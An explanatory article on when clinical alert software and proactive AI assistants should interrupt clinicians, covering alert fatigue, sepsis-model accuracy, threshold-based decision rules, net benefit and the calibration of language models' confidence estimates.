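# When a clinical AI assistant should speak up and when it should stay silent

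## Clinical alerts, and assistants that speak without being asked

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or advice at the point of care. Some of it responds only when asked, while a proactive assistant offers advice without being asked, usually in an on-screen message that appears while the clinician is doing something else. By 2017, more than 90% of US hospitals and 80% of clinics had electronic health records with some form of decision support, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019), a primer from PSNet, the patient-safety website of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality.

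A doctor on a hospital ward is about to order spironolactone, a diuretic, for a patient already taking the blood-pressure drug candesartan. Both drugs make the kidneys hold on to potassium, and too much potassium in the blood can cause dangerous heart rhythms. The software's drug database lists the pair as an interaction, which is a reason to warn the doctor. But the patient's latest potassium result is normal, and the doctor may already know the risk. The software can either interrupt or let the order through without comment.

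*Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025) uses this drug pair to explain how pharmacists at Erlangen University Hospital in Germany judged alerts. They asked whether an alert's content was correct, and then whether it mattered for the patient. The candesartan warning is correct, but they counted it as irrelevant when the patient's potassium was in the normal range. The software produced 1,799 alerts for 160 patients, a median of nine each. The pharmacists checked 647 alerts, nearly all of which the software had graded severe, and found the content correct in 535 and relevant to the patient in 105, about one in six of those checked. The hospital had already switched off 12 of the software's 19 checking modules.

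The potassium criterion is debatable because potassium may rise for days after a patient starts the second drug. A normal result is therefore more reassuring for someone who has taken both drugs for months than for someone starting the second today. But a system that ignores the result altogether treats both patients the same way.

### Fixed rules, risk scores and language models

Most decision support in use follows fixed rules that people write in advance. For example, a warning appears when someone orders a drug that the patient's record lists as an allergy. Even this simple rule depends on what counts as a match. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) describes the grades used at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital. In a definite match, the ordered drug is the one on the patient's allergy list.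 In a probable match, the two drugs belong to the same class, as codeine and morphine do. In a possible match, they belong to a looser group of drugs that might provoke the same reaction, such as the diuretic furosemide and the antibiotic Bactrim. Only 9.7% of the hospital's 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023 were definite matches. The rest were for drugs related to one on the list, and the rule doesn't estimate how likely a reaction is.

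Numerical risk scores do provide something like an estimate. A statistical model calculates a score from vital signs, laboratory results and other data, and an alert appears when the score exceeds a threshold set by the hospital. Hospitals use such scores to find patients who are about to deteriorate, and in particular those with sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. One example is the Epic Sepsis Model, from Epic Systems, a large American vendor of electronic health records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports, from the company's figures, that the model's second version was running in 731 hospitals by August 2025. At the four health systems in the study, the model scored every adult in the emergency department or on a ward from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The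 median patient at the University of Michigan received 93 scores in one stay, and each was another chance for a false alarm.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can also process the free text of clinicians' notes. Some now run in the background of routine care. OpenAI says that AI Consult checks every visit at Penda Health's primary care clinics in Kenya and that clinicians are forced to open only its most serious messages. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents ICUGuardian, an experimental set of cooperating language-model agents for intensive care. Clinicians assign monitoring tasks in ordinary language, and the system reassesses the patient every hour against a stored account of the illness, the treatment and its own earlier alerts. Yang and colleagues tested it on replayed records of past patients, so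 nobody at a bedside received its alerts.

These approaches mix in practice. ICUGuardian relies on a language model to propose alerts and on a fixed rule to hold back repeats.

### How alerts reach clinicians, and how many there are

An interruptive alert requires a response before the clinician can continue working. A passive alert is visible but needs no response. A hard stop, the most restrictive kind, blocks an action outright or nearly so. The Erlangen software lets a hospital choose, for each checking module, whether alerts interrupt prescribing or stay hidden until someone clicks a check button. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, reserve the word "alarm" for signals that a device, such as a bedside monitor, generates from a measurement like heart rate or from a technical fault, because alarms have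 different causes from decision-support alerts and call for different responses.

*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reports 51.1 million alert events at Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital system, between January and June 2023. Of these, 92.7% were passive or never reached a screen. The remaining 3.73 million were interruptive alerts, roughly 20,600 a day.

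An override is a clinician's decision to dismiss an alert or not follow it. Al Wahsh and colleagues analyzed hospital alerts other than drug-interaction and drug-allergy warnings, and found that override rates averaged about 75% for most alert types and 95% for the handful that fired most. The biggest contributor was an alert that nobody had verified the medicines a patient took at home. It fired 303,166 times in six months, and clinicians overrode it 99% of the time. Pharmacists and physicians share the job of verifying these medicines, and an expert panel at the hospital found that the alert fired when a physician opened the task before the pharmacist had finished, so it was accurate but the physician had no reason to act on it yet.

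The override rate alone therefore does not show whether overrides were right. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, reports that the studies it covers accept reasons such as a plan to monitor the patient, or evidence that the patient has already tolerated the drug, once reviewers have checked them against the chart. The reasons clinicians select on screen are weaker evidence. At the Alabama hospital, clinicians overrode 98.9% of allergy alerts, most often with "Interaction noted, will take precautions", yet physicians there told Masud and colleagues that they often expect the alert and pick any reason to get past it. That habit is part of alert fatigue, a decline in appropriate responses that PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019) attributes to the number of alerts and how trivial most of them are.

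### Useful alerts, false alarms, correct silence and misses

A patient either has the condition or does not, and the software either shows an alert or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) gives numbers for all four, from 145,885 visits in 2023 to two county emergency departments that used the first version of Epic's sepsis model.

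| | Patient had sepsis | Patient did not have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert shown** | Useful alert: 2,253 | False alarm: 4,930 |
| **No alert** | Miss: 3,180 | Correct silence: 135,522 |

Four standard measures come straight out of this table.

- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that trigger an alert. There were 5,433 visits with sepsis and the software flagged 2,253 of them, or 41%.
- Specificity is the share of non-cases that trigger no alert: 135,522 of 140,452, or 96.5%.
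- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that turn out to be true: 2,253 of 7,183, or 31%.
- The base rate is how common the condition is among the patients being watched: 5,433 of 145,885, or 3.7%.

False alarms outnumbered useful alerts by more than two to one despite a specificity of 96.5%, because the 3.5% false positive rate applied to a very large group of people without sepsis. A clinician deciding whether to believe an alert needs the positive predictive value, which depends on the base rate of sepsis as well as on the software.

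The figures also depend on what counts as a correct alert. The table counts an alert as correct if sepsis occurred at any time in the same visit. With a six-hour window for sepsis, Ostermayer and colleagues found a sensitivity of 14.7% and a positive predictive value of 7.6%. A hospital comparing two products' published percentages has to check that both use the same window.

Misses are the hardest of the four to count because an alert log doesn't record alerts that never appeared, so someone has to review the patients independently. In Erlangen, ward pharmacists routinely reviewed each patient's medication whether or not the software had flagged anything, and 158 of their 244 interventions came from that review without an alert. Not all 158 were software failures, since some will have involved problems that no module was designed to catch. But a doctor who took the absence of an alert to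 mean there was no problem would have been wrong about many of those patients.

### Likelihood, harm and what the clinician already knows

A confidence gate is a rule that lets the assistant speak only when its estimated probability of being right and useful passes a threshold. "Right and useful" covers three different quantities, which discussions of a system's confidence tend to conflate.

One is the probability that the finding is true of this patient, which is easy to confuse with the probability of a more general claim. Candesartan and spironolactone can almost certainly raise potassium, but this patient's potassium may be quite unlikely to reach a dangerous level. A gate that uses the general claim will allow an alert on every such order, which is more or less what rule-based interaction checkers do. PSNet recommends including the patient's own data in the rule, for example by warning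 about drugs that damage the kidneys only when kidney tests show that the patient is at high risk. Even a patient-specific estimate is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the cases rated 20% turn out to be true.

Severity is how much harm follows if the clinician ignores the finding. A 5% chance of anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction, justifies an interruption that a 50% chance of mild itching probably does not. For *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 22 people who receive, design or govern alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The clinicians would tolerate false alarms for serious conditions, but wanted fewer and less disruptive alerts as the stakes fell. The Alabama allergy alerts all halted the order in the same way, whatever the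 severity of the reaction. Itching, rash and nausea were the most common reactions behind the overridden alerts, and anaphylaxis accounted for 3.1%. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of the alerts about reactions that were not life-threatening and 98.5% of those about reactions that could be.

Novelty also matters, because an alert can be correct, and about something deadly, and still be worthless if the clinician already knows about the problem. In the emergency departments that Ostermayer and colleagues studied, the sepsis alert had a median lead time of 0 minutes, so in the typical case it gave no head start. The label "useful alert" in the top left cell of the table is therefore generous. One clinician in Boston told Khan and Schnipper, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it."

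The newer version of Epic's model does better on this count, and its results show that a hospital with more accurate alerts can get less advance warning from them. Wong and colleagues took the first order for antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis) as the sign that clinicians had recognized the problem. They then set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of cases. At Emory Healthcare in Georgia, 25% of flagged patients had sepsis, and for those patients the model was ahead of the clinicians by a median of 1.4 hours. At Michigan, only 13% of flagged patients had sepsis, but the median lead was 7.1 hours. Comparing the two hospitals only on positive predictive value would miss Michigan's longer lead.

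A patient's past tolerance of a drug makes harm less likely and suggests that somebody has already weighed the risk. Health professionals interviewed for *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* were more comfortable dismissing a warning if the patient had taken the same combination before without trouble. In Alabama, 70% of allergy alerts concerned a drug the patient had received before, and in 52% of all alerts the patient had received it after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues infer that the hospital could perhaps safely suppress roughly half to two-thirds of its allergy alerts. That may be right, but an administration record shows only that the patient got the drug, not whether the patient was well afterwards. The researchers also concede that clinicians may have been overriding every alert by reflex, in which case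 past orders are poor evidence that anyone judged the drug safe.

An assistant deciding whether to raise an alert needs to consider how probable the problem is, how severe it is, and how new the information would be to the doctor. If it considered only probability, it would raise alerts about trivial findings that are almost certainly true. If it also considered severity, it would still warn a doctor about sepsis the doctor is already treating. An assistant that considered only novelty would favor the most surprising findings, which are often wrong.

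Designers have left out novelty more often than the other two, although part of it is fairly easy to handle because a system can keep track of what it has already flagged. Yang and colleagues measured the effect of doing this in their replayed intensive-care records. For deterioration involving several organs, a plain threshold rule caught 84.6% of events but issued 45.3 alerts per event caught. Blocking repeats for 12 hours reduced that to 5.9 alerts, but the share of events caught fell to 69.7%. ICUGuardian, which holds back a repeat alert unless the problem worsens or returns, caught 71.4% with 2.6 alerts per event. Other parts of the system, including the stored patient history, also contributed to that result.

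Finding out what the clinician has noticed is harder. The doctors in Boston proposed that an order for blood cultures or a lactate test should switch off the sepsis alert, since the order shows that someone is already considering sepsis. But the record is often out of date because staff enter abnormal vital signs and other observations after the fact. The software also can't distinguish a doctor who has just recognized sepsis and is walking to the computer from one who has missed it.

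## The decision rule: when an alert is worth the interruption

An alert is worth showing when its expected benefit to the patient exceeds the expected harm of a false alarm plus the cost of interrupting someone. Medicine already had a rule of this kind for a similar decision, whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published it in 1975, and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give its general form. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. The benefit B is how much better off a patient with the disease is with treatment than without it, and the harm H is how much worse off treatment leaves a patient who doesn't have the disease. On average, treating is worth p·B − (1 − p)·H, which is positive when p is above this threshold:

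treatment threshold = H / (H + B)

If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%. The doctor should then treat at a probability of 10%, even though nine in ten such patients do not have the disease.

B is the benefit of treatment, which may be much smaller than the harm the disease does. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a drug that lowers the relative risk of a heart attack by 10% and causes a serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. If the two events are equally bad, the drug's benefit equals its harm for someone whose heart attack risk is 10%, because it lowers that risk by one percentage point. If the drug were twice as effective, the threshold would fall to 5%. A warning about a deadly condition can therefore have a high threshold if treatment barely changes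 the outcome.

### From treating to alerting

An alert does nothing for the patient until a clinician responds to it, and it takes up attention whether or not it is correct. The alert rule therefore needs to account for how likely the clinician is to respond and how much attention the alert takes up.

- B is the benefit to the patient when a clinician acts on a true alert.
- C is the harm when a clinician acts on a false one, for example by stopping a drug the patient needs.
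- a is the chance that a true alert leads the clinician to act.
- f is the chance that a false alert does.
- K is the cost of the interruption itself, which the clinician pays every time.

With silence as the zero point, speaking is worth p·a·B − (1 − p)·f·C − K. Collecting the terms in p shows that this is positive when p·(a·B + f·C) is greater than f·C + K, so the threshold is:

p* = (f·C + K) / (a·B + f·C)

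If clinicians followed every alert and interruptions had no downside, a and f would be 1, K would be 0, and the formula would reduce to the treatment threshold.

Suppose, for illustration, that B is 100, C is 5, K is 1, a is 0.5 and f is 0.1. The units don't matter because only the ratios affect the result. The threshold is 1.5/50.5, or about 3%. The plain treatment rule, with a harm of 5 and a benefit of 100, gives 4.8%. The alert threshold is lower because clinicians ignore nine out of ten false alerts before those alerts do any harm. The interruption accounts for two-thirds of the numerator, so doubling K raises the threshold to 5%, while doubling C raises it only to 3.9%.

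The response rate matters more than either. If clinicians act on only a tenth of true alerts, the threshold rises to about 14%. For a patient with a 10% probability of the condition, the alert's net value falls from 3.6 units, when clinicians acted on half of true alerts, to −0.5 units. The formula gives the same answer whatever the reason for the low response, but the reason matters to the hospital. It loses nothing by withholding an alert that clinicians ignore because they have already dealt with the problem. But if they have stopped reading alerts because there are so many, the hospital gives up a benefit that an alert they trusted could have delivered.

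To account for novelty, a should count only actions the clinician would not have taken anyway. Antibiotics ordered a minute after a sepsis alert look like a success in the log even if the doctor was about to order them. When a·B is smaller than K, the threshold is above 100%, so the software should stay silent even at a predicted probability of 100%.

### Why one confidence level cannot suit every finding

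The table uses the same response rates and interruption cost as the worked example; only the stakes differ. The values are again illustrative.

| Finding | Benefit of acting on a true alert (B) | Harm of acting on a false alert (C) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible anaphylaxis | 1,000 | 5 | 0.3% |
| The worked example | 100 | 5 | 3% |
| The same, but the response is risky | 100 | 50 | 11% |
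| Mild itching | 4 | 5 | 60% |

With a single 10% threshold for every alert, the software would stay silent about a 5% chance of anaphylaxis, which gives up 23.5 units on these numbers, and interrupt for a 20% chance of itching, which loses 1 unit each time. Moving the threshold up or down reduces one error and increases the other. The problem is worst for an assistant that covers many kinds of finding, such as a language model reading clinical notes, because it may assign the same 80% confidence to a missed heart attack and a missing vitamin prescription.

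A probability threshold is the minimum probability at which the software shows an alert, and the average alert will be well above it. A positive predictive value of 20% is therefore compatible with a threshold of 3%.

### Acting, asking and doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Eric Horvitz, 1999) gives nearly the same rule for office software. It describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that scanned the email a user was reading and offered to schedule meetings. A text classifier, trained on about 1,000 messages, estimated the probability that the user wanted help scheduling. Horvitz assigned a utility, a number for how good an outcome is, to each combination of the program acting or not and the user wanting help or not. These utilities set a threshold probability, above which acting has the higher expected utility and the program should act.

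The threshold for interrupting depends on the circumstances. It rises when users are concentrating on something else, because an unwanted window bothers them more, and falls when they are in a hurry, because they lose more if help fails to appear. A hospital doctor can be in both situations at once, so being busy is not automatically a reason for fewer alerts.

LookOut could also ask the user whether to go ahead. Asking does less harm than opening an unwanted calendar but is less useful than opening a wanted one, so its expected value rises more slowly with the probability that the user wants the calendar. LookOut therefore had two probability thresholds. It did nothing below the lower one, asked between the two, and opened the calendar and filled in the appointment above the higher one.

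A passive alert can be the same kind of middle option in clinical software. Suppose that a passive version of the alert in the worked example takes only 0.05 units of attention, but clinicians act on 10% of true alerts and 2% of false ones. The passive alert is worth showing above a probability of 1.5%, and the interruptive one is better above 3.3%. If the passive version drew almost no response, there would be no range in which it was the best choice.

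### Speaking now or looking again later

So far the rule treats the decision as a single event, but new measurements keep arriving. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer extended their rule to cover a doctor who can order a test first. Below a "testing" threshold the doctor should withhold treatment, and above a "test-treatment" threshold the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and base treatment on the result. For software, the equivalent of ordering a test is often waiting for a result that is already on its way.

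In the worked example, the patient has a 5% probability of the condition, and speaking now is worth about 1 unit. Suppose a blood result due in an hour will either raise the probability to 20%, which happens one time in four, or rule the condition out. Waiting for the result, and speaking only if the probability rises, is worth 2.15 units if the delay does no harm. Waiting is still better as long as the delay removes less than 45% of the benefit of acting. An assistant may therefore be right to hold back an alert that is already above its threshold, depending on how fast the patient can get worse.

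Besides waiting for more evidence, the assistant can wait until the clinician is easier to interrupt. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) weighs the harm of delaying an alert against the disruption of interrupting, and applies the method to email by estimating how critical each message is. A clinical version could hold a moderately urgent alert until the doctor finishes writing an order, with a limit on how long it may wait. Without a limit, the assistant could keep waiting for another result or a quieter moment and never raise the alert.

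Repeating the decision frequently is feasible, but getting the timing right is hard. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention*, built ProAgent, which watches video and chooses between silence and a response at each update, for instance when a pot is about to boil over. In their timing tests, it received new observations every 200 milliseconds. When they told the system what kind of event to watch for, its F1 score, which combines the share of correct responses with the share of events caught, was 42%, against 36% for the best competitor. It made 0.04 unmatched responses per minute. When the instructions gave only a general role, another system, Dispider, made fewer unmatched responses than ProAgent, but its F1 score was 1% because it hardly ever spoke.

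### Net benefit: judging a whole system

The threshold settles one patient at a time. To compare whole prediction models, Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, turned it into a score. They started from the idea that the probability at which a patient would opt for treatment reveals how that patient weighs a missed case against a false alarm. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a 2008 follow-up, gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy at a cancer risk of 20% but not at anything lower. He regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because the odds at 20% are one to four. The same odds convert false positives into the currency of true positives:

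net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × pt / (1 − pt)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, n is the number of patients, and pt is the threshold probability. A decision curve plots a model's net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside that of intervening on everyone and on no one. A model that does worse than either of these policies isn't worth using at that threshold.

In the two county emergency departments, for example, the sepsis alerts had a net benefit of 0.0137 at a threshold of 5%, equivalent to finding about 14 sepsis cases per 1,000 visits with no false alarms. Flagging every visit would have had a net benefit of −0.0134. The alerts did better than flagging every visit or flagging none at any threshold between 2.3%, the share of unflagged visits in which the patient had sepsis, and 31%, the alerts' positive predictive value. If an alert counts as correct only when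 sepsis occurs within six hours, the upper limit drops to 7.6%. A hospital willing to accept ten false alarms for each true one, a threshold of about 9%, would then switch the system off, though it would keep it without the six-hour requirement.

This form of net benefit has no separate term for interruptions, but using p* as the threshold accounts for them. The odds at p* are (f·C + K) / (a·B − K). In the worked example, one true alert is worth about 33 false ones, or six if clinicians act on only a tenth of true alerts. Vickers and colleagues also describe a deduction for "test harm", meaning burdens that fall on everyone the model assesses, such as an extra blood test. Software that reads data already in the record imposes little such burden.

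They also warn that it is a fundamental mistake to pick the best threshold from the curve. The range of reasonable thresholds has to be set first, based on the harms, and the curve then shows whether the model is worth using within that range. If a model scores well between 30% and 40%, that is no reason to wait until the risk is 30% to act.

### How recent proactive agents make the choice

Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, applied a cost-based gate to an assistant that offers unrequested help with coding, writing and everyday tasks. PRISM estimates the probability that the user needs help and, separately, the probability that the user would accept an offer. A rejected offer has a false-alarm cost, and silence has a miss cost if the user needed help and would have accepted it. Comparing the expected costs gives this rule:

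speak if P(accept) ≥ false-alarm cost / (false-alarm cost + P(need) × miss cost)

If a miss is weighted twice as heavily as a false alarm, the agent should speak up only if the probability of acceptance is at least 33% when need is certain, 50% when the probability of need is 50%, and 83% when it is 10%. Unlike the alert rule, this rule assigns no penalty to interrupting a person who accepts.

The test used 233 recorded clips of user activity. Three language models voted on whether each moment called for help that the user would accept. On a sample of 229 events, the vote agreed with the majority view of seven volunteers 89% of the time. Of PRISM's offers, 77% were correct, compared with 72% for DeepSeek-R1, the larger model that generated PRISM's training data, and 48% for GPT-4o. When people did the grading, PRISM's lead over DeepSeek-R1 was about four points. All three systems caught at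 least 98% of the moments that called for help. The two comparison models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results don't show whether current models would need a separate gate.

Fu and colleagues also tested PRISM with parts removed. When the gate used acceptance alone, only 46% of its offers were correct, which they attribute to users accepting helpful suggestions that come at the wrong time. A clinical assistant needs something close to PRISM's separate estimate of need, since a doctor may agree with an alert without having needed it. PRISM also ran a slower second pass when its first estimate fell within 0.1 of the threshold, about 11% of cases. This raised the share of correct offers from 71% to 79%, while running the slow pass every time gave 75%. Pauker and Kassirer's middle zone follows the same logic: more information is worth having there because it could change the decision.

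A threshold that varies with need requires reliable probability estimates to beat a fixed one. In one comparison, before training had improved the underlying model's estimates, a fixed threshold of 50% caught 92% of the moments that called for help, and 72% of its offers were correct. The threshold that varied with need caught 72% of those moments, and 68% of its offers were correct.

The paper is also unclear about which gate produced PRISM's main results. In an appendix, the code's default threshold rises with need, whereas the threshold Fu and colleagues derive falls, and a footnote attributes the reported results to the default version. Yet when they increased the penalty for false alarms relative to misses, the system went from catching 100% of the moments that called for help to catching 90%, as the derived rule predicts. The experiments support estimating need and acceptance separately,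 but they are weaker evidence for the particular threshold.

*PASK* (Xie, Hu et al., 2026) describes an assistant for meetings, lessons and daily life that has a more general objective. The objective is the total value of help over time minus a penalty for interruption, which is multiplied by a weight λ. At each step the model can stay silent, give quick help, or consult its stored knowledge of the user and then decide whether to speak. In 100 real sessions, it was right on 83% of turns where the user needed help and 85% of turns where the user did not, an average of 84.2%. The best competitor, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 80.8%. Several others did well only on turns where the user needed no help. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, was right on 93% of those turns but only 39% of turns where the user needed help.

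The objective describes PASK's goal better than its training. Xie's team trained the model with rules about format and timing and a language model's scores for whether help was necessary, so nobody measured how much an interruption burdened a user. Users in these sessions also needed help on 42% of turns, so the results are weak evidence about conditions as rare as sepsis.

None of these three tests involved clinicians or patients, and ICUGuardian's replayed records could not show the burden of an interruption either. Fu and colleagues name two limits that would matter more in a hospital. PRISM uses fixed penalties, although a miss can do more harm as a deadline approaches. They also say future versions need hard safety constraints so that the gate cannot suppress critical warnings. A hospital would need a short list of alerts that bypass the calculation.

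### If nobody can measure the costs

A hospital has no instrument that measures B, C or K, so the formula relies on guesses, but every threshold already contains such a guess. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* works through a 5% threshold, which amounts to treating a missed disease as 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. A hospital that accepts a vendor's default setting has accepted some such ratio without examining it.

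People can also state the ratio without putting a number on each harm. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking a doctor how many biopsies would be acceptable to find one dangerous cancer, and an answer of ten means a threshold of 10%. LookOut let users enter either the utilities or the thresholds. *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (Horvitz and Apacible, 2003) describes models that estimate the cost of interruption from recorded events, but for computer users, not hospital staff.

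A survey partly tests whether such answers are any good. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) gave 41 participants, nearly all practicing physicians, written cases of pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) and acute myeloid leukemia. Fewer chose treatment as the ratio of benefit to harm fell, as the threshold model predicts. But thresholds calculated from published benefits and harms predicted their choices less well than a model that also used each doctor's expected regret, which the doctors marked on two sliding scales. This was true even though the instructions stated the probability above which treatment was justified. Doctors' own thresholds are therefore likely to differ from those that trial data imply, and the survey can't show which would work better for deciding when to alert. It also covered only treatment decisions, so it provides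 no evidence about how well clinicians can judge the burden of an interruption.

The other half of the reply is sensitivity analysis, which means varying the uncertain numbers and checking whether the decision changes. In the worked example, if K ranges from 0.5 to 5 and a from 0.1 to 0.9, the threshold ranges from 1% to 52%. That is too wide to be useful, because a patient with a 15% probability gets an alert under some assumptions and not under others. But if the hospital knows that clinicians act on half of true alerts, the same range of K gives a threshold between 2% and 11%, and the patient at 15% always gets an alert. The response rate is also easier to measure than K, because a hospital can compare what clinicians do with and without the alert.

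## Where the confidence estimate comes from and how far to trust it

The threshold rule compares a probability with a cutoff, so it works only if the probability is roughly right. The table uses 1,000 invented patients and the worked example's 3% threshold to show what happens if the software's scores are double or half what they should be.

| Patients | Share who have the condition | Calibrated score | Doubled score | Halved score |
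|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 300 | 2% | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| 150 | 4% | 4% | 8% | 2% |
| 50 | 20% | 20% | 40% | 10% |

With calibrated scores, the software alerts on the 200 patients in the bottom two rows, and those alerts are worth 508 units in total. With doubled scores, it also alerts on the 300 patients whose real risk is 2%. Each of those extra alerts loses about half a unit, so the total falls to 361. With halved scores, the software alerts on only 50 patients, and the total is 430. The decision rule is correct in all three cases, and the lower totals come from the miscalibrated scores.

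All three sets of scores put the patients in the same order. The area under the curve (AUC) measures only that order. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC is 0.75 for all three sets, so a hospital could not tell them apart by AUC alone. But poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. A hospital that discovers its scores are doubled can halve them, or move the cutoff to 6%, and recover all 508 units. Neither adjustment would correct a poor ranking, because both leave the patients in the same order.

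The expected calibration error, the usual summary of calibration, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and observed frequency across the groups, giving larger groups more weight. The doubled scores have an error of only 2.7 percentage points because most patients' scores are near zero, where doubling changes little. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, describe this problem in MRI data where about 95% of the answers were negative, and propose giving groups with few predictions more weight. Even that version would barely reflect the difference between 2% and 4%, which determines whether the assistant alerts here. A hospital therefore needs to know how well calibrated the scores are near its own threshold.

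### Risk scores and stated confidence

Developers fit a conventional risk model's score to recorded outcomes. If they fit it as a probability, the score is usually about right for patients like those in the development data and less reliable for others. A score from 0 to 100 is not necessarily a percentage.

A language model has no ready-made confidence score. It writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on probabilities. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* points out that a model can word an answer confidently even when the probabilities behind it were spread over several options. The simplest way to get a score is to show the model the case and its own answer and ask for a confidence from 0 to 100. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and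 colleagues (2026) did this with 2,000 questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties, from MedMCQA, a collection based on Indian medical entrance exams.

| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 6.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 9.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 9.4 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 12.7 |

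Gemini 2.5 was second in accuracy but fifth in calibration, because it was overconfident. Calibration error varied even more by subject than by model. Averaged over the six models, it ranged from 4.1 points for skin conditions to 14.1 for social and preventive medicine, so one confidence cutoff for every specialty would let through more wrong advice in some than in others. Boie and colleagues are wrong to infer from a 10-point error that at least one answer in ten is confidently wrong, since a model that states 70% confidence and is right 60% of the time also has a 10-point error.

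Patients' records, unlike exam questions, often don't include the right answer. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood et al., 2026) replaced the correct option in 500 MedMCQA questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose that option 38% of the time and GPT-5 only 19%. But GPT-5's average stated confidence fell from 81% on the original questions to 69% on the altered ones. It gave a wrong answer with high confidence on 19% of questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4o and 76% for Mistral-7B, a small open model. GPT-5 guessed more often than GPT-4o, but its confidence was a better warning that it was guessing, which is what a confidence gate needs. The test is somewhat unfair to all the models because the questions were still complete. A model could work out the answer, see that it wasn't listed, and reasonably not call the information insufficient.

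Newer models are often better calibrated, but not always. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of general rather than medical questions, calibration error fell from 14.1 points for Claude Opus 4.5 to 6.9 for Opus 4.6, and from 19.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 8.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it was 34.4 for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A hospital that picks a small, cheap model to screen every record may therefore get much worse confidence estimates than it would from a leading model.

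Developers can also write severity levels into the prompt instead of using a numerical confidence estimate, as they did for AI Consult, but they need to check the model's choice of level against outcomes in the same way.

### Token probabilities and repeated answers

Some vendors let users see the probability the model gave each token. For a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter can serve as the confidence estimate. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared this estimate with the confidence the models stated, using nine models and 2,522 US licensing-exam questions. The AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence, depending on the model, and 0.71 to 0.87 for token probability. GPT-4o was right 98% of the time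 when its token probability was above the best cutoff and 66% of the time when it was below. That cutoff rounds to 100%, so the probability was useful for sorting answers but misleading if read as the chance that an answer was right.

Token probabilities aren't always available. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini because of this, and Tahermazandarani and colleagues could not get them for GPT-5. Token probabilities are also harder to interpret when the model writes a diagnosis in words. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wrong diagnosis, "anticholinergic toxicity", that the model wrote as five tokens. The first token, "Ant", had a very low probability, but the others had probabilities close to 1, so the average was 0.75.

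Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often its answers agree. This requires several runs per patient, and it measures how much the model's answers vary, not how likely the disease is. Ren and colleagues describe a patient whose only symptom is a fever. Flu, a cold and pneumonia are all possible, but the model may answer flu every time because flu is common in its training data. The answers then agree almost perfectly even though there is little evidence for that diagnosis.

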